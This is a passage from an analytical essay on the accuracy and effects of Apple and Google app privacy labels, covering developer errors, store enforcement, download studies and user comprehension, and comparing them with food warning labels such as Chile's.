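A label that hasn't changed may still be accurate, since the app's use of data may not have changed either. Several developers gave this reason when the researchers emailed them. Developers' own admissions are better evidence of neglect. In one of 19 interviews, a developer said that he concentrated on his most popular app and that the labels of his other apps were probably out of date. A participant in the study by Li and colleagues found that his published label omitted users' contacts, because nobody had updated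 it when the team added a feature that collected them.

The timing of the changes also suggests that many labels were overdue for correction. The share of apps that had ever changed their label rose from 2.9% in May 2023 to 5.2% in January 2024. During those months Apple announced privacy manifests, files in which SDK makers describe the data their code collects. It seems unlikely that so many apps happened to start using data differently at the same time.

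In larger companies, the label may not be anyone's job. One interviewee said that "everybody does little bits and pieces of it". Another assumed the label was fine once Apple had approved the app. Most interviewees had no formal process for checking their labels, though almost all were confident the labels were accurate.

Alsahdi and colleagues also tested whether changes to labels brought them closer to the apps' privacy policies, using a language model to work out what label each policy implied. At the level of Apple's broad groups, such as "Data Linked to You", 11,596 apps' labels moved closer to the policy and 9,942 moved further away. For the categories of data within those groups, 9,637 moved closer and 10,981 moved further away. Changes were about as likely to move a label away from the policy as towards it, but this is weak evidence about accuracy because the policies are so unreliable.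 One interviewee, for example, used the same policy for all of his games to avoid maintaining 20 different ones.

Only 1.8% of the developers contacted by email replied, and most of those who did worked alone or for small companies. The interviews therefore show how neglect happens, but not how many wrong labels it causes.

### Rules that allow omissions

Some labels leave out data flows because the store allows it. Google exempts data sent to service providers, transfers that users agree to, and data processed only briefly. Together, these exemptions can leave a lot of data flows off a label.

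Suppose a running app sends each user's route to an analytics company that works as the developer's service provider. After showing a consent notice, it also sends the route to an advertising network. It sends the user's weight to a server that uses it to calculate the calories burned and then immediately discards it. The developer has to declare location as collected, since it leaves the phone, but can truthfully declare that the app shares no data with third parties. The user's weight doesn't have to appear on the public label. Someone who read this label would have little reason to suspect that an advertising network gets their running routes.

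The service-provider exemption also weakens some evidence of under-reporting. Khandelwal and colleagues found advertising or analytics SDKs in 42% of 15,000 popular Android apps whose developers had declared that they shared no data. They concluded that developers were clearly under-reporting. Some probably were, but Google treats analytics services as service providers, as Alomar and colleagues point out, so an app with only an analytics SDK could have a correct label.

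Even researchers disagree about how Google's two main terms, "collected" and "shared", relate. Khatun and colleagues treated labels that declare shared data but no collected data as a sign of error. Khandelwal and colleagues think such a label can be right, because an SDK may send data to its maker without the developer receiving it. Developers presumably struggle with the distinction too.

Apple's rules also have gaps. Developers don't have to declare data that Apple collects through services such as its maps, or data that websites collect when an app lets people browse the open web. Xiao and colleagues found 169 apps that passed sensitive data to websites by opening the phone's browser. A Brazilian bank's app, for example, added the user's precise coordinates to the web address it opened, and the page then sent them to 50 other addresses, some belonging to advertising companies. The app's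 label didn't mention location. The researchers reasonably consider this an abuse of the exemption for browsing the open web.

An omission that the rules allow isn't an error by the developer. To remove it, the store would have to change the rule, because better instructions or stricter enforcement wouldn't help.

### What the stores do about wrong labels

*Existence, Antecedents and Consequences of Non-Compliance in Mobile App Markets* (Kesler, Skiera and colleagues, 2024) describes both stores as running an honor system, in which they mostly investigate a label only after a complaint or press coverage. The developer may then have to correct the label or face the usual penalties, such as a rejected update. There are anecdotal reports of both stores removing apps, but neither explains how it checks labels.

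Google catches some omissions. One developer quoted a notice in which Google said it had detected undeclared data leaving the device and would reject updates to the app after August 22, 2022 if the problem remained. Some developers now rely on such notices instead of working out the answers themselves. One told Alomar and colleagues, "Sometimes we know the answer, sometimes we choose at random", and explained that the team then waits for Google's decision and fixes whatever is wrong. Only 21% of the developers in that survey said that Google doesn't check labels for accuracy.

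Developers can't rely on the store to notify them of every error in their labels, because it misses some. Of the 7,377 children's apps that Alomar and colleagues tested in 2023, 828 sent an advertising ID, location or similar personal data. At some point during the tests, 284 of those 828 had no label and another 207 had an inaccurate one.

Google also seems to check only for under-reporting. Developers told Khandelwal and colleagues that Google looks for data that an app sends without declaring it, but not for data that it declares without sending. One developer therefore declared everything the app could possibly collect, including phone numbers, which it didn't collect. Another declared data collection because Google wouldn't otherwise publish the app. Google may have been right about that app, because developers often forget that data collected by an SDK counts as theirs. More than 3,500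 apps listed at least six of Google's seven purposes for every type of data they collected, which looks more like box-ticking than a description of the app.

Over-reporting protects the developer from Google but makes the label less useful. If a cautious developer says an app collects phone numbers when it never does, people comparing two apps may choose the one that actually collects more.

Stores may have more effect when they regulate what apps do instead of what developers declare. Google has banned apps from collecting advertising IDs from children and restricted which advertising SDKs children's apps can use. Alomar and colleagues found that 8.8% of children's apps sent the advertising ID in 2023, compared with 59% in a similar study from 2018. Android itself and the selection of apps also changed in those years, so the rules may not explain the whole drop, but studies of labels have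 found no comparable improvement.

### What an omission can earn

Advertisers pay more to show an ad when they know which device it will appear on, because they can target it based on what the person has done in other apps. This gives developers a reason to send the device's advertising ID. They also have a reason to leave this off the label if they think disclosing it would put users off.

Kesler and colleagues measured this using records from a company that bids for ad space on behalf of advertisers. When an app has space for an ad, it offers the space in an automatic auction, and bidders can see whether the offer includes the device's ID. The records covered real users, so the researchers didn't need to run the apps themselves. They looked at auctions in 19 countries in November 2023 for 852 apps available from both Apple and Google, three-quarters of them games.

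They treated each combination of app, store, country and advertising exchange as a separate observation. An observation counted as an undeclared transfer if the label didn't mention the device ID but more than 5% of the ads came with one. Almost 40% of the apps had at least one such observation in either store. The average rates are lower:

| | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Apps whose label mentioned the device ID | 82% | 67% |
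| Apps with at least one undeclared transfer | 17% | 33% |
| Average share of an app's observations with an undeclared transfer | 11% | 29% |
| Average share of an app's ads that came with the ID | 31% | 78% |
| Estimated extra advertising revenue from undeclared transfers | about 10% | about 70% |

Google's exemptions shouldn't explain many of these cases. The exemptions for service providers and user consent cover only sharing, so the developers should still have declared the device ID as collected. The researchers accepted any mention of a device ID on the label, so that declaration would have been enough.

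To estimate the extra revenue, the researchers needed a counterfactual, meaning an estimate of what these apps would have earned if they hadn't sent the ID. They first compared the prices of ads with and without the ID, adjusting for the app, the country, the store and the format of the ad. On iPhones in the United States, ads with the ID cost 74% more. They then assumed that without the ID, every ad would have sold at the lower price. If s is the share of an app's ads that come with the ID and m is the extra that advertisers pay for it, the gain is:

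(s × (1 + m) + (1 − s) × 1) − 1 = s × m

For an American iPhone app that sends the ID with 60% of its ads, the gain is 0.60 × 0.74, or about 44%. The average is much higher on Google's store partly because far more Android ads come with the ID.

This calculation assumes that the ID causes the whole difference in price. On an iPhone, however, an app gets the real ID only if the user agrees to tracking, and people who agree might be worth more to advertisers for other reasons. It also assumes that the app would have sold as many ads without the ID, and that the price of ads without the ID would have stayed the same. If every app stopped sending IDs, advertisers could no longer buy ads with IDs instead, and that price might rise.

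A bigger problem is that the 10% and 70% measure what apps gain from sending the ID, not what they gain from hiding it. A developer can make the label accurate either by no longer sending the ID or by declaring it. A developer who declares it keeps the higher ad prices and loses only the users whom the honest label puts off. If an honest label would drive away 2% of an app's users, hiding the ID is worth roughly 2% of the app's revenue, however much advertisers pay for the ID, and if nobody reads the label, hiding the ID is worth nothing.

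### Honest mistakes or profitable ones

Alsahdi and colleagues think inaccurate labels come mostly from uncertainty and disorganisation rather than bad intent. Kesler and colleagues suspect more deliberate behaviour, at least for advertising IDs. If most errors are honest, we would expect developers to declare too much as well as too little, and to make mistakes about worthless data as often as valuable data. If developers falsify labels for money, most errors should be omissions of data that advertisers pay for.

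Much of the evidence fits honest error. The developers Li and colleagues watched both over-reported and under-reported the data their apps collected. The most common omissions in the traffic audits were technical details worth little individually. On Google Play, Khandelwal and colleagues found that between June 2022 and May 2023 about 45,000 apps went from declaring no data collection to declaring some, while 44,000 went the other way. Some of these apps must have changed what they collected, but such an even split looks more like confusion than an attempt to hide data collection.

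Changes to Apple's labels were much more one-sided. Alsahdi and colleagues found that 14,056 apps dropped the label "Data Not Collected" and only 1,604 adopted it. Allowing for how many apps had each kind of label, apps were more than ten times as likely to drop it as to adopt it. This suggests that many of the original labels understated data collection. But "Data Not Collected" is the quickest answer on the form, so a developer in a hurry would choose it without intending to deceive.

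Omissions are a poor test of honesty because developers also leave things out through ignorance. A developer who doesn't know that an SDK collects location data won't declare it. A false purpose, such as "App Functionality" for data used in advertising, is a better sign of self-interest, though not proof of it.

The 40% figure can't settle the question either. Almost all of the apps that Kesler and colleagues studied sent the device ID somewhere, so almost all of them should have declared it. The only mistake those developers could make was to leave it out, which was also the profitable one. If they had filled in their labels by tossing a coin, the study would have found that half of them were making money from false labels.

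The same app often sends the ID in some countries or through some exchanges but not others, which the researchers argue hints at a deliberate choice. But the labels were the same in every country, so the variation reflects how the apps handle data rather than how developers fill in forms. For example, undeclared transfers were four percentage points less common for users in the EU, which must be because apps sent the ID less often there.

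Other results support different explanations. Older apps had fewer undeclared transfers, which fits the idea that developers learn from experience, while an app's popularity and ratings made no clear difference. Undeclared transfers were more common on Google's store, where the ID brings in more money. That fits the profit explanation, but the stores also differ in other ways. An iPhone app must ask permission to track in a pop-up before it can get the ID, which reminds the developer that tracking is happening. It would also be strange to hide tracking on the label and then ask users about it directly, although by then they have already installed the app.

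Most errors are probably honest mistakes at first, given how easily developers misread the form and how bad the SDK instructions are. Money seems more likely to affect which errors persist. A developer losing users because of an exaggerated label has a reason to recheck it, but one earning well from an undeclared ID does not. When Kesler and colleagues repeated their measurements in April 2024, 95% of the observations had the same compliance status as before. Where an undeclared transfer did disappear, it was because the app had stopped sending the ID, not because the developer had declared it.

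Developers of popular, ad-funded games are also harder to excuse than hobbyists. Two-thirds of the apps in that study had more than 10 million installations, and companies that make their money from advertising should know that they send advertising IDs. Researchers could test whether developers leave these IDs off their labels on purpose by comparing how often the same developers omit valuable data and equally obscure data with no commercial value, but none of these studies did.

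A developer's response to an error may reveal more than the error itself, though the response can also be hard to interpret. Alomar and colleagues checked many children's apps twice in 2023, a few months apart. Among apps with missing or incomplete labels, 57 had added the missing entries by the second check. Another 41 had removed device identifiers from their labels but still sent them.

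## Whether privacy labels change which apps people install

The more people an honest label would put off, the more a developer gains by hiding a data flow. Two studies give very different estimates of this effect. Bian, Ma and Tang (2023), in *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy*, estimate that an iPhone app's weekly downloads fell by 14% when its privacy label appeared. Garg and Telang (2022), in *Impact of App Privacy Label Disclosure on Demand*, find that free apps slipped by only about half a percent in the App Store's rankings. The labels probably did put some people off, but far fewer than 14%, because Apple made another change during the period Bian and colleagues studied that could also have hurt iPhone apps, and interviews suggest that most users never noticed the labels.

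### Comparing each app with its Android twin

Bian and colleagues started with the 10,000 most downloaded apps in the United States in 2020 and kept the 7,692 that existed for both iPhone and Android. By August 2021, 6,344 of these had a label in the App Store. Google had no labels yet, so the Android version of each app could serve as a comparison. The researchers used weekly estimates of downloads and revenue from the analytics company Sensor Tower for January 2020 to August 2021.

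Their method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose that before its label appears, a torch app gets 1,000 downloads a week on iPhones and 500 on Android. Afterwards it gets 946 on iPhones and 550 on Android. Android downloads grew by 10%, so without the label we would expect iPhone downloads to have grown by 10% too, to 1,100. The actual figure is 14% below that, and they would attribute the whole shortfall to the label. Anything that affects both versions equally, such as a lockdown or a change in the app's popularity, cancels out. The method fails if something other than the label affects only one version.

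Apps with a label had an average shortfall of about 14% in downloads and 15% in revenue from subscriptions and in-app purchases. The margin of error is wide, and the data are consistent with a download shortfall anywhere from about 6% to 22%.

The 14% is also a gap between platforms, not necessarily a fall in an app's iPhone downloads. Adjusted for season and longer trends, downloads rose around the label date by about 20% on Android and 6% on iPhones. Developers had to add the label when they next updated the app, and an update may attract new users. To check that updates weren't causing the gap, Bian and colleagues repeated the analysis with fake label dates, such as each app's first update after 14 December 2019, and found no significant effect.

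Apps that declared tracking did worse:

| | Shortfall in downloads | Shortfall in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Apps that declared no tracking | 6% (not statistically significant) | 9% |
| Apps that declared tracking | 17% | 20% |

Bian and colleagues describe the effect as 2.2 times as large for apps that track. That ratio fits the revenue figures, but the ratio for downloads is about 2.6.

Popular apps lost a smaller share of their downloads, presumably because they are harder to replace. Downloads fell short by about 8% for apps in the top tenth of their category by market share, compared with 14% for the rest. The averages count every app equally, so total iPhone downloads probably fell short by less than 14%. 9to5Mac's *Do an app's privacy labels influence your decision to download it?* (2025) cites Threads, Meta's social network. People questioned why its label listed health and fitness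 data, but this had virtually no effect on its growth. People who want to join their friends on Threads can't do so through a different app.

### Following the charts

Garg and Telang collected the rankings of the top 100 apps in each of 22 App Store categories from November 2020 to June 2021. They compared each app's rank in the 30 days before its label appeared with its rank in the 30 days after. They didn't use Android apps as a comparison.

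For free apps, each group of data on the label was associated with a slightly worse rank: 0.48% for "Data Used to Track You", 0.52% for "Data Linked to You" and 0.46% for "Data Not Linked to You". An app in 40th place with all three groups would slip by about 1.5%, or less than one place. Paid apps showed no significant change.

Unlinked data was associated with almost as large a drop as tracking, which is odd. Either people reacted to any entry on the label, whatever it said, or something else that happened around the same time, such as the update itself, caused the drops. Garg and Telang can't tell which because they had no comparison group.

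The results for individual categories are also hard to interpret. Strategy games that declared tracking fell by 3.7%, but sports apps that did so moved up the charts. Garg and Telang suggest that openness may have earned the sports apps some trust. With so many categories, though, we would expect some to rise and others to fall by chance.

### Why the two results differ

A change in rank isn't the same as a change in downloads, so the two figures need converting before we can compare them. A common model of store charts is a power law, in which an app at rank r gets this many downloads:

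D = c × r^(−a)

Here *c* is a constant and *a* measures how steeply downloads fall down the chart. For small changes, the percentage fall in downloads is *a* times the percentage slip in rank. If *a* is 1, the top app gets twice as many downloads as the second and three times as many as the third. In that case, a half-percent slip in rank means half a percent fewer downloads.

Garg and Telang point out that small changes in rank can matter a lot near the top of a chart, but no realistic value of a could turn a 0.5% slip in rank into a 14% fall in downloads. That would require an a of about 28, and the top app would then get over 200 million times as many downloads as the second. Even for an app that slipped by 1.5%, a would have to be above nine, which would give the top app hundreds of times as many downloads as the second.

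A better explanation is that ranks are relative. If three apps with 1,000, 800 and 600 downloads each lose 14%, they keep the same places in the chart. Labels reached most popular apps within a few weeks, so if labels made people download fewer apps overall, Garg and Telang would have missed most of the effect.

Garg and Telang should still have seen a difference between apps that track and apps that don't. According to Bian and colleagues, apps that declared tracking lost about 10% of their downloads on top of whatever other apps lost, and about 60% of apps declared it. If a is 1 and every app in a chart already has its label, an app that tracks should have slipped about 4% in the chart, because the 40% of apps that don't track would gain on it. That is about eight times what Garg and Telang found.

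Some of the remaining gap comes from which apps they studied and for how long. They included only apps that were in a top 100 chart both before and after the label appeared. Popular apps lose less, and this selection also leaves out any app that fell off the chart. They followed each app for only 30 days after its label appeared, while Bian and colleagues followed some for more than eight months and saw the shortfall grow. Bian and colleagues think it grew because more people became aware of the labels.

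Apple's tracking prompt is another possible reason. Apple introduced it on 26 April 2021, during the period that Bian and colleagues studied. Android had no such prompt, so difference-in-differences can't separate the prompt's effect from the label's. For an app that published its label on the first day, nearly half of the "after" period in their data also came after the prompt. For apps that published later, the share is higher.

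The prompt could reduce downloads even if nobody read a label. Jin (2023), in *The Supply and Demand For Data Privacy*, a set of slides discussing the paper, notes that the prompt made it harder to work out which ads had led to which results. A games company that can't tell which ads bring in iPhone users may buy fewer ads and get fewer downloads. This would probably affect apps that track people the most, the same pattern that Bian and colleagues attribute to the labels. They also found bigger losses for apps that use data for third-party advertising, although users have to tap through to a label's details to see what the data is used for.

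Jin asks how much of the label's effect came from the prompt, and Bian and colleagues don't answer this. The robustness checks they report with their main result leave out Christmas, add data from 2019 and change the sample of apps, but none uses only data from before the prompt arrived. They analyse the prompt separately only for its effect on share prices. They treat it there as a more noticeable version of the same information, because investors reacted to it at once but took about 40 days to react to the labels.

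The prompt can't explain all of the shortfall, because for apps that track, it began in the week the label appeared, which for most apps was months before the prompt. But the 14% is an average over the whole period, so it may include some effect of the prompt. Repeating the analysis with data only up to April 2021, when the prompt arrived, would show how much of the shortfall the labels caused. Google's introduction of labels in 2022 offers another test. If labels reduce downloads, Android downloads should have fallen relative to iPhone downloads.

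Later work by the same team hasn't settled the question. Bian, Ma and Tang (2024) give the same 14% and 15% in a conference version of *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy*. In *The Demand for Data Privacy* (2025), they registered a plan for a survey experiment that would show people a made-up app with either a long privacy policy, a label or a tracking prompt, in five waves of 600 people each. The experiment could show whether people react differently to a label and a prompt, but not what reduced downloads in 2021.

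Developers' behaviour is another reason to doubt the larger figure. If declaring tracking reduced an app's downloads by about 10%, we would expect many developers to stop tracking, or at least to stop declaring it. Jin raises this puzzle too. In five quarterly checks up to September 2022, Bian and colleagues counted only 95 cases of an app removing tracking from its label and 308 of an app adding it, among more than 7,000 apps with labels. Tracking may be worth more to developers than the lost users, and some of the additions were probably corrections. Still, developers can see their own download figures, and few acted as if the label was driving people away.

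An app that declares tracking seems more likely to lose a few percent of its downloads than 14%, though little-known apps with close substitutes probably lose more. If so, a developer who leaves tracking off the label avoids losing only a few percent of the app's downloads.

### Few people notice the labels

Privacy labels are meant to be read when people are choosing an app, but many people have already chosen one before they see its label. For *How Usable Are iOS App Privacy Labels?* (2022), Zhang, Feng and colleagues interviewed 24 American iPhone users for about an hour each in early 2022. Most said they already knew which app they wanted when they opened the App Store, because of a friend, an article or an ad. When they did compare apps, they looked at features, reviews and price. Privacy was rarely a reason to choose or reject an app at that point, although some people had later deleted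 apps over privacy concerns.

Apple's labels had been in the store for more than a year by the time of the study, but most participants didn't know about them. Some had scrolled past them without reading. Only a few said they had read a label, and one of those people was probably thinking of something else. An app's label sits below its screenshots, ratings, reviews and update notes, and many participants never scrolled that far.

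This makes it even harder to believe that people reading labels caused the 14% fall, since a label can't directly deter more people than read it. Zhang and colleagues use "a few" to mean less than about 15% of participants, and here it refers to people who had read at least one label in over a year, not people who read one before each download. With only 24 participants, the true share of readers could be quite different. News coverage can also reach people who never read a label. But for labels to cause a fall that large, many people would have to hear about each app's label, and nearly all of them would have to reject the app.

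### Understanding and believing them

When Zhang and colleagues showed participants the labels of the DoorDash and Chipotle apps, every participant misunderstood or was confused by at least one term. Users, like developers, misunderstood the word "tracking". Some thought it meant following their location or recording what they did in the app. Most couldn't explain how "Data Used to Track You" differed from "Data Linked to You". The label links to Apple's definitions, but only a few participants noticed the link and even fewer tapped it.

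These misunderstandings can make a label seem better or worse than it should. One participant described tracking roughly as recording orders within the DoorDash app, then talked about deleting the app when she learned that tracking included sharing data with other companies. Others were alarmed to see "Photos or Videos" on the DoorDash label and wondered whether the company could look through their photos, though the entry may only have covered pictures that people send to customer support.

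Google's label is easier to follow in some ways. Lin, Birrell and Juneja (2023), in *Data Safety vs. App Privacy*, interviewed 12 Android users and 12 iPhone users and showed each group its own store's labels for the same three apps. The Android users found Google's distinction between collected and shared data more intuitive than the iPhone users found Apple's groups. Google also states when a developer has declared no data of a certain kind, while Apple leaves the empty group out. These missing groups had puzzled some of Zhang and colleagues' participants.

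But Google hides more of the detail. If a developer declares four or more types of data in a group, the short label on the app's page names only two and gives the number of others. Even on the full label, users have to open each entry to see what the data is used for. Most Android users didn't, and missed important information. They were also surprised by how much Google's definitions leave out. Their surprise is worrying because disclosure with exemptions is only honest if readers know about the exemptions.

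Most of Zhang and colleagues' participants wrongly believed Apple had reviewed or verified the labels, and some trusted the labels because they trusted Apple. Others learned from the disclaimer at the top that Apple hadn't checked them. About half assumed the labels covered everything an app collects.

To find out whether labels make people better informed, we need to compare what readers believe about apps with what the apps do. *Are Bite-Size Data Safety Details a Healthy Diet* (Frik, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for ten Android apps for remote medical appointments. The researchers surveyed 1,256 Americans, 855 of whom saw a label. Each of the 855 read one app's Google Play description, answered questions about what data the app collected and who received it, then read its Data Safety section and answered the questions again. The researchers compared the answers with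 recordings of the apps' network traffic.

Reading the label changed people's expectations and how likely they said they were to use the app. It often made them more confident that they understood what the app did with their data, but not necessarily more accurate. The conditions favored the label, since nobody could leave the page until 90 seconds had passed. The traffic recordings were from August 2022 to October 2023 and the labels from March 2024, so some apps may have changed in between. Even so, more confidence without more accuracy is a bad result for medical apps, where people may reveal more if they feel safe.

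### What people say they would do

People react strongly to privacy labels when researchers show them the labels. In *I would not install an app with this label*, Balash, Ali and colleagues (2024) asked 1,505 Americans to imagine installing either a note-taking app or a social media app. Each person saw three labels, one at a time, and rated how each would affect their willingness to install the app. Each label either listed one category of data in one of Apple's groups, such as "Location" under "Data Linked to You", or had only the words "Data Not Collected".

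People said they would be less willing to install the app in about three-quarters of answers about labels that mentioned tracking, and in fewer than half of answers about labels for data not linked to the user. "Data Not Collected" was the only label that made people more willing.

The paper's most striking figure is that the odds of people reporting that they were less willing to install an app were 304 times as high when the app used "sensitive info" for tracking. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose 5% of people would be less willing to install an app after reading "Data Not Collected". The odds are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 304 gives odds of 16 to 1, which is a probability of 94%, or about 19 times the original 5%. The comparison is also with the most reassuring label possible, rather than with no label at all.

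Balash and colleagues accept that their results may be an upper bound. People like to appear careful about privacy, and nobody in the survey had to give up an app they wanted. A real label also contains many entries, so each one would probably matter less. The apps participants already had show how weak the link between concern and behaviour can be. One participant called data collection "a small price to pay for free apps". Of those asked about the social media app, 62% were at least somewhat concerned about its use of their information, but 88% already had such an app. For note-taking apps, 34% were concerned and 49% had one.

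### What might work better

Lorrie Cranor, who helped develop the original privacy label in 2009, co-authored both interview studies. In one of them, Zhang and colleagues criticize Apple's version on several grounds. The label is too far down the page. It repeats the same data under each purpose, which about half of the participants found confusing, when a table could show data types and purposes together. Users who dislike an entry can do nothing about it except go without the app, and they can't search the store for, say, photo editors that don't collect location. Apple and Google also define some of the same terms differently.

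Zhang and colleagues also doubt that people could keep up with the labels even if the design improved. Participants in their study had an average of 124 apps on their phones, about twice as many as they thought. The researchers suggest that software could read the labels instead and alert people only to the practices they care about. People would then not have to read every label, but the software would still rely on what developers report about their own apps.

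Earlier experiments partly support these ideas. Lin and colleagues describe tests in which people found information faster and more accurately in the 2009 design, a table of data types and purposes, than in ordinary privacy policies. In another experiment, labels led people to pick more private apps when the alternatives were otherwise similar. This effect depended on people seeing the label, and Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which users rarely noticed one placed among the images on an app's store page. Users were more likely to notice and remember a label that appeared after they had downloaded the app.

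Apple's tracking prompt shows how much timing and control can matter. By February 2022, only 18% of users shown the prompt had agreed to let apps track them, according to Bian and colleagues. The prompt covers much of the same ground as the "Data Used to Track You" label, but people can't miss it, and they can refuse tracking and still keep the app. If they object to tracking disclosed on a label, they have to give up the app. The low rate of agreement suggests that many people dislike tracking and that the label gives them a poor way to act on it, but it doesn't show that 82% of people would reject an app because it tracks them.

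### When a trusted label is false

Even unreliable labels can help people who read them. Suppose there are 100 weather apps and 60 of them send users' locations to advertisers, but the developers of 20 of those 60 leave this off the label. Someone who picks an app at random has a 60% chance of getting one that shares their location. If they avoid the 40 apps that declare it and pick at random from the remaining 60, 20 of which share location secretly, the chance falls to 33%.

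This person mistakenly thinks the risk is zero. Balash and colleagues warn that labels may give people a false sense of security. People can protect themselves in other ways, such as typing in their city instead of letting the app use their location. A false label could leave them worse off than no label, because they are less likely to take such precautions after reading a label that doesn't mention location, especially if they think Apple checked it.

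Errors that readers notice can also make them distrust the company. Chipotle's label listed names, email addresses and phone numbers under "Data Not Linked to You", which Zhang and colleagues think may have been a mistake. It puzzled many of the participants who saw it, and one said she now felt that the company was lying to her. Most label errors are less visible. A label that omits a data flow gives readers nothing to question, so a clumsy entry is more likely than an omission to make them lose trust.

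## What food labels changed, and how accurate they are

Food companies, like app developers, write their own labels. Simple warnings on packages have changed what people buy, mostly when the warning surprised them. Companies have also changed recipes to avoid printing the warnings. In random tests in the 1990s, the figures on American food labels were mostly accurate, but the regulator then stopped running such tests.

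### How much labels change what people buy

In *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes*, Song and colleagues (2021) pooled 134 studies of labels that use colors or warnings to help shoppers interpret nutrition information. Traffic-light labels color each nutrient red, amber or green. Nutrient warnings state that a product is high in a nutrient such as sugar, and health warnings mention an illness. All three increased the odds that people would choose a healthier product, by a factor of 1.5 for traffic lights, 1.65 for health warnings and 3.61 for nutrient warnings.

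If 30% of shoppers would pick the healthier of two products without any label, 39% would pick it with traffic-light labels, 41% with health warnings and 61% with nutrient warnings.

The effect on how much people eat is smaller, because the healthier product still contains calories. *The estimated impact of mandatory front-of-pack nutrition labelling policies on adult obesity* (2025), a modelling study for England, takes its estimates from the same review. It assumes that traffic-light labels cut the energy people buy in packaged food by 6.5%, and nutrient warnings by 12.9%. For a 600-calorie meal of packaged food, those cuts are about 39 and 77 calories. The margins of error are wide, and the cut from warnings could be anywhere from 48 to 107 calories. The researchers also assumed that the effect never fades, because they had no evidence on how it changes over time.

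Many of the studies behind such estimates are experiments, which may overstate how much labels affect people in shops. *The effect of 'Traffic-Light' nutritional labelling in carbonated soft drink purchases* describes plenty of research on whether labels help people identify healthier food in controlled settings, but very little on what people buy. We saw the same problem with privacy labels. People in surveys said the labels would put them off apps much like the ones they already had.

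Results can differ when people spend money. In *Impact of health warning labels and calorie labels on selection and purchasing*, Clarke, Ferrar and colleagues tested labels on drinks in an online shop and found no evidence that health warnings reduced how much alcohol people bought. Calorie labels may have reduced the calories they bought, though the researchers urge considerable caution about that result. Most drinkers presumably know that alcohol is bad for them, but fewer may know how many calories it contains.

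### Why surprising warnings work best

Chile provides better evidence because its government required warnings on real products nationwide. From June 2016, packaged foods needed a warning on the front if they contained more than 350 calories or 22.5 grams of sugar per 100 grams. Similar limits applied to sodium and saturated fat. Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023) studied the effect on breakfast cereal in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, using purchases made between 2015 and 2018 by 524,000 regular customers of Walmart, Chile's largest food retailer.

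One study compared sales of cereals that received warning labels with sales of those that did not, in the same stores before and after the law, adjusting for price. Sales of the labeled cereals fell by 26.4% relative to the others, and the gap lasted through March 2018, when the data ended.

This difference can arise even if fewer than a quarter of buyers gave up those cereals, because each person who switches from a cereal with a warning to one without it lowers sales of the first and raises sales of the second. If a store sells 100 boxes of each and 15 buyers switch, it then sells 85 and 115, and 85 is 26% less than 115.

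The average also combines products with very different results. To find out which warnings would have surprised people, the researchers asked 1,500 people in Argentina, which didn't have the labels, to estimate the sugar and calories in each cereal. People ranked the cereals fairly well by sugar (the correlation with the true amounts was 0.76) but poorly by calories (0.26).

The researchers then split the cereals with warnings by how many calories people had thought they contained. Sales of the cereals thought to be relatively low in calories fell by about 40% and stayed down. For cereals that people already thought were high in calories, sales dipped at first, but the effect faded after six months.

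Barahona and colleagues explain this with a model of how people update their beliefs. Suppose a shopper's best guess for a cereal is μ calories per 100 grams, with uncertainty σ (the standard deviation of a bell curve around the guess). A warning means that the true figure is above the legal limit T, so the shopper can rule out everything below T. The new best guess is:

new guess = μ + σ × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), where z = (T − μ) / σ

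Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the curve below z.

Suppose a shopper thinks a granola has 300 calories and a chocolate cereal has 420, with σ at 50 for both and the warning limit at 350. Seeing a warning on each raises the shopper's estimate for the granola by about 76 calories, to 376, but raises the estimate for the cereal by only about 8, to 428. If the shopper cares about calories, the granola loses far more of its appeal.

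Chile's law also restricted advertising of these products to children and banned their sale in schools, so labels may not explain the whole drop. But the advertising restrictions seem unlikely to explain why sales fell most for cereals that adults thought were healthy.

Other results from Chile mostly fit. Araya and colleagues, as reported by Barahona and colleagues, found that the warnings reduced demand for breakfast cereal but not for chocolate or cookies, which few people think are healthy. Taillie and colleagues found a significant decline in purchases of drinks with warnings, which fits less well because people have long known that ordinary soft drinks are high in sugar. That study compared purchases before and after the law, so other changes in those years could have contributed to the decline.

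The panel on the back of a package contains far more information than a warning, but a shopper has to find it and then work out whether 380 calories per 100 grams is a lot. With a warning, the shopper can tell at a glance. Apple's privacy label is more like the panel. It lists types of data without indicating which are unusual for that sort of app, so people may not realise when an entry should surprise them. Even a clear warning might have little effect for an app like Threads, since many people already assume that Meta collects a lot of data.

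### How food companies responded

Shoppers who never look at a warning can still benefit from it if the company changes the recipe. In 2016, before Chile's law took effect, 55 of the cereals in Barahona and colleagues' data were above its calorie limit of 350. By 2018, companies had brought 13 of them down to the limit or below, including eight right at it. Of the 27 cereals that had been above the sugar limit, nine had dropped below it, six of them to between 20 and 22.5 grams.

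Companies clearly changed these recipes with the limits in mind. A cereal that goes from 23 grams of sugar to 22 loses its warning but is hardly any healthier. Still, some companies made larger cuts, and on average the sugar content of cereal fell by 11.5% and its calories by 2.8%.

To separate the companies' contribution from the shoppers', Barahona and colleagues built a model of the cereal market and ran it with different people free to respond:

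- If only shoppers respond, they get 6.8% less sugar and 0.6% fewer calories from cereal. The researchers value the benefit to them at 1.1% of what they spend on cereal, taking account of health, taste and price.
- If companies can also change prices, the benefit is 7% smaller, because cereals without a warning become more expensive.
- If companies can change recipes as well, the benefit rises to 1.8%.

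So shoppers' choices account for about 60% of the total benefit, and the companies' responses for the rest. That split applies only to cereal and depends on the model's assumptions, including that companies could replace a cereal's sugar without changing its taste. Barahona, Otero and colleagues (2025) later estimated in *Food Labeling Policies* that Chile's labels reduced sugar intake by 9% and calorie intake by 6% across food categories. Companies reformulated much more in some categories than in others, probably because some recipes are cheaper to change.

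If companies couldn't change their recipes, the best limit would be the one that gave shoppers the most information. But companies can change them, so Barahona and colleagues calculate that a stricter limit would work better, cutting sugar intake by a further 38% and increasing the benefit to consumers by 20%.

Outside Chile, the evidence on how companies respond to food labels is patchy. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices* (2023) reviews 39 studies, 21 of them about Australia and New Zealand. The historian Xaq Frohlich suggests in Time that the American nutrition panel, which Congress made compulsory in 1990, may have had its greatest effect on companies, which cut saturated fat and sodium and added fiber and protein. But he adds that they often just replaced one unhealthy ingredient with another, and that diet-related illness kept rising.

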